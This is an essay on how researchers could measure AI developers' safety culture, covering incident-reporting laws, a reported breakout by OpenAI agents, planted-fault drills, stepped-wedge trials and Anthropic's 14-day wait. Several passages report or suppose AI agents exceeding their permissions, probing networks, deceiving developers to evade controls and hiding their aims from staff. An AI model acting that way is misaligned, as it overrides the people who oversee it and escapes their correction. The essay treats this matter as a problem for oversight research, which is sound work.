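| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
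| First yearly summary of incidents | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
| Official list of large developers | no | yes | yes |
| Anonymous internal channel for concerns | yes | no | yes |
| Yearly outside audit | no | no | from 2028 |

The incident reports will probably be the least useful part. Arnold and Llerena point out that the three laws define a "critical safety incident" identically, and that three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as an injury or death. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but the deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

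A California official told legislators in August that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* says that similar breaches at Anthropic and Meta didn't trigger the law either. If a summer with several breaches produces no reports, the yearly count of reports may well be zero for every developer.

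When a developer does have to report, it must give the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. The description might not reveal how staff found the problem or how long they took to respond. Developers can file reports through a confidential portal, according to *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a page from the state's emergency services office (Cal OES). The public summaries will combine reports from all developers and leave out their names, so they can't show whether the developers with good practices had fewer incidents.

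A state could fix this without naming any developer. Researchers would send the agency one list of the four highest-scoring developers and another of the four lowest-scoring, and the agency would return the total number of incidents for each list. Those totals would still be anonymous and aggregated, though the agency's lawyers might want clearer permission before releasing them.

Other parts of the laws look more promising. California and Illinois require large developers to let staff who work on catastrophic risk raise concerns anonymously, and to give those who do monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken. The updates should create a dated record of what happened between concern and decision, which is one of the records the study needs. California also requires large developers to publish and justify any material change to their safety frameworks within 30 days.

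The Illinois audits could be the best source, because developers covered by the law can't decline to take part. Auditors will examine internal controls and governance and report material departures from the developer's framework, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report. But the auditors will mainly check whether a developer follows its own framework, so a developer that promises little could pass easily.

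Lawmakers may soon ask more of developers. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, and say California needs to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces recommendations to expand incident reporting and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

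Arnold and Llerena suggest that fuller reports could cover when the breach began, when the developer detected and stopped it, how soon it told the people affected, and whether staff had seen similar incidents before. These details would describe safety practices as well as the incident. New York might be able to collect them without a new law, since its oversight office can add reporting requirements. To calculate incident rates, researchers would also need every developer to report its total use.

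### Secrecy, gaming and changing practices

Developers have good reasons to keep these records private. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, arguing that a lack of safeguards led to it, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026). A developer's lawyers could reasonably object to giving researchers a list of ignored warnings.

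Even when OpenAI let outsiders investigate the attack, it restricted what they could examine. Mission Local reports that investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, could study only 18 days of activity. They also agreed not to look into how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had investigated and fixed the failures. These subjects would matter most to a study of safety culture, so researchers would have to secure access to them before enrolling anyone.

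Brundage and colleagues note that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. They suggest that a few auditors could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. For this study, the auditors could take away only counts, such as the share of concerns decided within 30 days. An outside keyholder could store the list that links scores to developers. These steps would not guarantee secrecy. A court might still order researchers to hand over their notes, and readers could probably guess which developer was which. Some developers might refuse to take part for that reason, and the study would not work if many did.

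Secrecy also needs limits. If researchers found evidence of immediate danger, they would have to warn the developer, and perhaps the authorities. The warning might prevent the incident that the score predicted, so they should record the warning and leave the original score unchanged.

Gaming is easier to deal with. A developer that knows researchers will measure how quickly it decides on concerns can close every concern within a week by rejecting it. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should protect their criteria against gaming but don't say how a study like this would do it. One way is to publish a list of 40 possible measures and draw ten at random after the set date. If a developer had improved its results on only ten of the 40, the draw would include, on average, just two or three of those. To do well reliably, it would have to improve on most of the measures, which might make it safer.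 Researchers could also use logs from before they announced the study, since a developer could change those only by falsifying them.

The hardest objection is that practices may change before researchers can count enough outcomes. Anthropic and Meta, for example, have backed away from promises to halt development. Practices can also become stricter. According to The Next Web, OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules because of its agents' breakouts. Brundage and colleagues warn that some audit findings could become misleading within days or weeks, though they expect safety culture to change more slowly.

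Researchers could repeat the main records every quarter and keep every version. The registered test would still use the first score, so nobody could later choose the most flattering date. A second analysis, also registered in advance, would match each incident with the last record made before it began. If agents started probing a network in May and the developer discovered this in July, the analysis would use the March record, even if managers had introduced an excellent new review process in August.

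## Experiments inside an AI developer

A study of eight AI developers could reliably detect only a very large difference in incident rates. But a large developer has dozens of teams that researchers could compare instead. Twelve teams can be divided into two equal groups in 924 ways, compared with 70 for eight companies, so chance is much less likely to produce an extreme result among the teams. Teams at one company also share executives, finances and disclosure rules, which removes many of the other possible explanations for a difference between companies.

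Comparing teams within one company can't show whether a good board or chief executive makes the company safer, because every team has the same board and chief executive. A practice that works at one developer may fail at another, though several developers could run the same trial to check.

The two designs below are proposals. One introduces a practice to teams in random order, and the other plants harmless faults to see whether staff report them and managers act. Both borrow from methods used in places such as hospitals, call centers and airports.

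### Introducing a practice in random order

Suppose a developer wants all 12 of its engineering teams to hold a short review before they give an AI agent internet access, and to let any team member block that access. It has enough trainers to prepare three teams per quarter. If the most eager teams go first, they will probably look better than the others whether or not the reviews help. Choosing the order at random avoids this problem and takes almost no extra effort.

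Statisticians call this a stepped wedge trial. *The stepped wedge trial design* (Brown and Lilford, 2006) reviewed 12 studies that used or planned to use it, and recommends it for practices that will probably do more good than harm, or that an organization can't introduce everywhere at once. According to *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial*, if the main purpose is to measure the effect, researchers can justify making some groups wait only if they are genuinely unsure whether the practice works. If a developer is confident that the reviews prevent harm and could train every team now, it should do so.

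Stepped wedge trials have precedents in ordinary workplaces. *Design, rationale and analysis plan for the Stand Up for Health trial* describes a trial of a health program at 11 call centers, which the researchers randomly assigned to five different schedules. *Research objectives and general considerations for pragmatic clinical trials of pain treatments* mentions another, of a workplace program for back pain.

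The main danger is mistaking a general trend for an effect of the practice. In the invented example below, the reviews have no effect, but the share of faults that staff report rises by five percentage points a quarter in every team. An asterisk marks the quarters in which a team holds reviews.

| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Quarter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams 1–3 | 40% | 45%* | 50%* | 55%* | 60%* |
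| Teams 4–6 | 40% | 45% | 50%* | 55%* | 60%* |
| Teams 7–9 | 40% | 45% | 50% | 55%* | 60%* |
| Teams 10–12 | 40% | 45% | 50% | 55% | 60%* |

Comparing teams within the same quarter correctly shows no difference between those with reviews and those without. The overall average is ten points higher with reviews (55% against 45%) only because the quarters with reviews come later. Researchers don't always handle trends over time carefully enough. *Analysis and reporting of stepped wedge randomised controlled trials* examined ten completed trials and found that only six reported the trend, and that one analysis made no allowance for it.

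*Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine* points out that the design can also show whether a benefit fades. That would be useful to know, since the Indian weaving plants later dropped about half of the practices consultants had taught them. The primer adds that teams ideally wouldn't know their start date but in practice may need time to prepare.

### Planting harmless faults

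Nobody knows how many real faults each team missed, but researchers would know the total if they planted the faults themselves.

Many airports already do this by adding recorded images of bombs and guns to X-rays of real bags, because the real items are so rare that security officers get little practice at finding them. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that many countries require this and warn that some of the images look unrealistic, which could make the system less effective. Faults that look fake would be a problem at an AI developer too, because staff would learn to recognize drills instead of real faults.

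Suitable faults might include a safety test logged as complete despite an empty results file, a made-up transcript in which an agent exceeds its permissions, or an unused account with more access than it should have. Researchers would record whether anyone reported the fault within a week, whether a manager decided what to do about it, and whether someone fixed it. Outside scorers could judge the managers' responses without knowing which teams had adopted the new practice. If an AI agent checks a team's work before people see it, the researchers should also record whether a person or the agent found the fault.

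Researchers could also have volunteers raise invented concerns. For example, a volunteer might tell a manager that a test seems too easy for the model, and the researchers would see what the manager does. This is closer to what matters in a safety culture, but riskier, because the manager might delay a real launch over an invented problem or decide that the volunteer is a troublemaker.

No drill should involve planting a fault in a safeguard that protects the public. Someone outside the teams should keep a list of the planted faults and remove any that staff miss before those faults can cause trouble. Staff should treat every fault as real until this person confirms that it was planted, because otherwise someone may dismiss a dangerous fault as another drill.

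### Twelve teams and 240 faults

Suppose researchers randomly choose six of the 12 teams to adopt the reviews. The researchers then plant 20 faults in each team's work. The six teams without reviews report 48 of their 120 faults (40%), and the six with reviews report 72 of theirs (60%).

To judge whether chance could explain this, the researchers compare the 20-point difference with its standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary from one trial to the next. If every fault were independent of the others, the standard error would be

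√(0.4 × 0.6/120 + 0.6 × 0.4/120) = 0.063,

or 6.3 percentage points. Dividing 20 by 6.3 gives about 3.2 standard errors. If the reviews made no difference, a gap this large would appear less than 0.2% of the time.

But the outcomes for faults within a team are not independent. Some teams have an alert engineer who reports nearly everything, and others have a manager who discourages reports. The intra-team correlation measures how similar outcomes are within a team. It is 0 if outcomes in the same team are no more alike than outcomes in different teams, and 1 if each team reports all of its faults or none. A value of 0.05 is a reasonable guess, since in the US nuclear survey the plant where people worked explained about 6% of the variation in their scores.

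With 20 faults per team, the correlation multiplies the variance of the difference by

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95.

The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it grows by a factor of √1.95, or about 1.4, to 8.8 points. The difference is now only about 2.3 standard errors. The 240 faults carry as much information as 123 independent ones.

A difference of 2.3 standard errors still passes the usual threshold for significance, which is 1.96. But if the true effect is 20 points, another trial of the same size could easily miss it. Results from repeated trials would form a bell curve centered on 2.3 with a standard deviation of 1, and about 62% of that curve lies above 1.96. This percentage is the trial's power, its chance of detecting an effect of that size. The 62% is correct only if the researchers already know how much teams vary. If they have to estimate this from only 12 teams,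 power falls to about 53%.

More teams would help more than more faults. The table uses the simpler calculation.

| Teams | Faults per team | Intra-team correlation | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20 | 0.05 | 62% |
| 12 | 40 | 0.05 | 74% |
| 24 | 20 | 0.05 | 89% |
| 12 | 20 | 0.20 | 30% |

The last row shows how much the number of teams needed depends on the guess about the correlation. Researchers could estimate the correlation from a few weeks of drills before introducing any new practice, and then decide how many teams they need.

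### Spillover and trust

Teams at the same company share managers, code and lunchrooms, so a useful practice may spread to the comparison teams before they are supposed to have it. If this raised reporting in those teams from 40% to 50%, the difference between the groups would halve, and statistical power would fall from 62% to about 20%. The researchers could wrongly conclude that the practice doesn't work.

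A developer could reduce spillover by assigning the practice to whole departments instead of teams, but a company with four departments has only six ways to choose which two adopt it, so no result could be statistically significant. It would probably be better to assign by team, choose a practice that needs training or special access, and ask staff in the comparison teams whether they have started to copy it.

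Staff may also behave differently because they know about the drills. This is partly unavoidable, since a company should tell its staff that drills will happen, though not when. If both groups know, the comparison between them is still fair, but both may report more than usual. To see how much more, researchers could find real faults in logs from before the drills began and count how many of those faults staff reported.

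Engineers' trust may be harder to protect. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that airports also use the false images to identify officers who are bad at finding threats. If an AI developer used drills this way, its engineers would have a reason to resent them and might report every trivial oddity to protect themselves. Researchers should therefore not share individual results with managers, and the company should agree in advance not to use the drills in performance reviews.

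Branch and Olson report that trust, accountability, respect and fairness tend to go together in an organization. If they are right, engineers who feel tricked by a drill may become less willing to raise real concerns, which would damage the culture the study is meant to measure. The researchers could survey staff anonymously every quarter about whether they still trust the reporting system, and agree in advance to stop the study if reported trust fell below a set level.

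### Anthropic's 14-day wait

AI developers also change their practices for their own reasons, and researchers can compare what happened before and after. These natural experiments provide weaker evidence than a trial because the company chooses when to make the change and often changes several things at once.

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described several such changes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. One is that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier of capabilities before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants to slow a cycle in which each model helps build a stronger one, and he proposes that the law require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

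Critics have mostly discussed how much delay this adds. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, multiplies 14 days by six generations of models and considers the resulting 84 days hopelessly inadequate. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that keeping up the wait while AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Lifland usefully published these estimates before any results, but nobody can check them directly, because nobody will see when the milestones would have arrived without the wait.

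Amodei calls the wait an experiment, but its effect on safety would be hard to isolate. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, paused the general release of new frontier models, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) adds that more than 100 staff are moving to safety work. If Anthropic has fewer incidents in 2027, any of these changes could be the reason.

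To learn much from the wait, researchers would need several records from before it began:

- Definitions of a model that "advances the frontier" and of capabilities research. Without them, a team that wants the new model early could describe its project as safety research.
- The dates on which Anthropic finished training each earlier model and first used it for capabilities research. If teams usually took ten days to start anyway, the new rule adds only four.
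- The date and severity of each safety problem that staff found in those models, and how many people were looking.
- The results that would lead Anthropic to lengthen the wait, keep it or drop it.

Anthropic could learn from these records even before the next model arrives. Suppose staff had found 20 serious problems in the last four models, five of them within 14 days of training and 14 within 75 days. Waiting 14 days before using the models for capabilities research would then have given Anthropic a chance to fix 25% of the problems first, and waiting 75 days would have raised that to 70%. These would be rough estimates, because staff might search harder during an official wait.

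Anthropic has judged another change in a more testable way. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal set in February to develop an internal method of finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders whom Anthropic pays to find such weaknesses. Anthropic named the comparison group and a deadline in advance, and later compared its automated system with outsiders' findings from April to September. The test still left room for judgment, because Anthropic itself decided whether its findings were "more substantial in aggregate".

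### A surrogate that improved while patients died

Even a perfect trial using planted faults could show only that a practice leads staff to report more of them. Reporting is a surrogate outcome, and a practice can improve a surrogate while making the outcome that matters worse. A well-known example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) of the late 1980s, in which drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats increased deaths.

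People who have had a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and those who have many are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors therefore hoped to save lives with drugs that suppress the extra beats. Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989* explains that the trial enrolled only patients in whom a drug had been shown to suppress them. The researchers then randomly assigned each patient to that drug or a placebo.

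After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch. The drugs were supposed to prevent deaths from irregular heartbeats, but 43 patients taking them died that way, compared with 16 taking the placebo. The researchers stopped giving patients the two drugs, and *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how they continued with a third.

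Fainting, heart failure and new heart attacks were about equally common in both groups, so a researcher who counted these less serious events because deaths were too rare would have concluded that the drugs were harmless. According to the original report, the reason for the extra deaths was unknown, so reasoning about how the drugs worked might not have revealed the danger either.

Something similar could happen with fault reports. Suppose a developer has 200 real faults per quarter, ten of them serious, and its managers have time to check 100 reports. A campaign persuades staff to report more faults, but they also become more nervous and send in more false alarms.

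| | Before the campaign | After the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Real faults that staff report | 80 | 120 |
| Serious faults among them | 4 | 6 |
| False alarms | 20 | 80 |
| Total reports | 100 | 200 |
| Reports that managers check | 100 | 100 |
| Serious faults that managers check | 4 | 3 |

Reporting rises from 40% to 60%, as in the 12-team trial, but managers check fewer serious faults because they can't tell which reports matter. The campaign would look like a success in a trial that counted only reports. This is a good reason to also measure what managers do and to plant a few serious-looking faults among many trivial ones.

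Branch and Olson recommend that anyone who designs a safety culture program write out the steps by which it should work. For a reporting campaign, the steps might be that staff notice a fault, they report it, a manager decides to fix it, and the repair prevents an accident. Drills can test every step except the last, which is the step at which the heart drugs failed.

Researchers can get somewhat closer to the last step by also counting real incidents, such as agents exceeding their permissions. If teams with the new practice had fewer incidents as well as better drill results, the evidence would be considerably stronger. But CAST could reveal the drugs' harm because 89 of its patients died, and AI developers have had no catastrophes to count. A catastrophe might also come from a model that hides its aims so well that staff have nothing to report.

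How good the evidence needs to be depends on what a developer wants to do with it. Adopting a cheap reporting channel based on drill results seems reasonable, provided the company watches for overload. Relaxing another safeguard because staff now do well in drills would be much riskier.

### Can anyone test a culture?

Some researchers would object that such trials misunderstand what a culture is. Kroll, Smart and colleagues made this argument in *Unsafe at any AUC* (July 2026), writing that the elements of a safety culture "are not deployable artifacts with predictable risk-reduction effects". They borrow the point from Susan Silbey, who complained that engineers treat culture like an operating system that someone can install.

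In their view, culture affects which actions people see as possible and legitimate, but that alone doesn't make the actions happen. A junior pilot may feel free to overrule a captain, but whether that prevents a disaster depends on whether the airline has already decided to accept a short-term loss for safety. Before the Challenger disaster, managers went ahead with the launch even though engineers had repeatedly warned against launching in the cold.

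Kroll and colleagues also discuss Silicon Valley Bank, whose risk department ran a test showing that higher interest rates could badly damage the bank. The department responded by changing the assumptions in its model, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years later. The bank would have done well on a drill that checked only whether staff found the problem.

This is a strong argument against installing a "safety culture package" and expecting accidents to fall by a known amount, but a weaker one against testing particular practices. Kroll and colleagues themselves accept that some team training can substantially improve safety by helping people overcome hierarchy and rigid roles. A trial can test the effect of such training without anyone having to define or install a culture. Zohar and Polachek tested a practice in much this way when they gave supervisors feedback and measured the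 effect on their teams' safety audits.

Their argument limits what a trial can prove. If the effect of a practice depends on executives, incentives and past experience, a result from one AI developer may not hold at another, or at the same one after its leadership changes. They also cite experiments in which playing devil's advocate had limited effects when the dissent wasn't sincere or the rest of the group saw it as a formality. Staff could come to see drills as a formality too.

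Kroll and colleagues write that being allowed to raise a concern is different from preventing the outcome, and that what matters is whether the organization has agreed beforehand to treat the concern as decisive. Researchers could test part of this argument by giving all 12 teams a rule that managers must answer every concern within five days, and giving half of the teams a written list of conditions, such as a missing safety test, that automatically stop a launch. The researchers would then leave safety tests out of rehearsed launches and count how many launches went ahead in each group.

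If the automatic rule stopped many more of them, that would support Kroll and colleagues' view of what matters. But executives might still override the rule when it blocked a launch worth billions of dollars. Researchers can't plant a fault that expensive, so they would have to study the records of real launches to find out.
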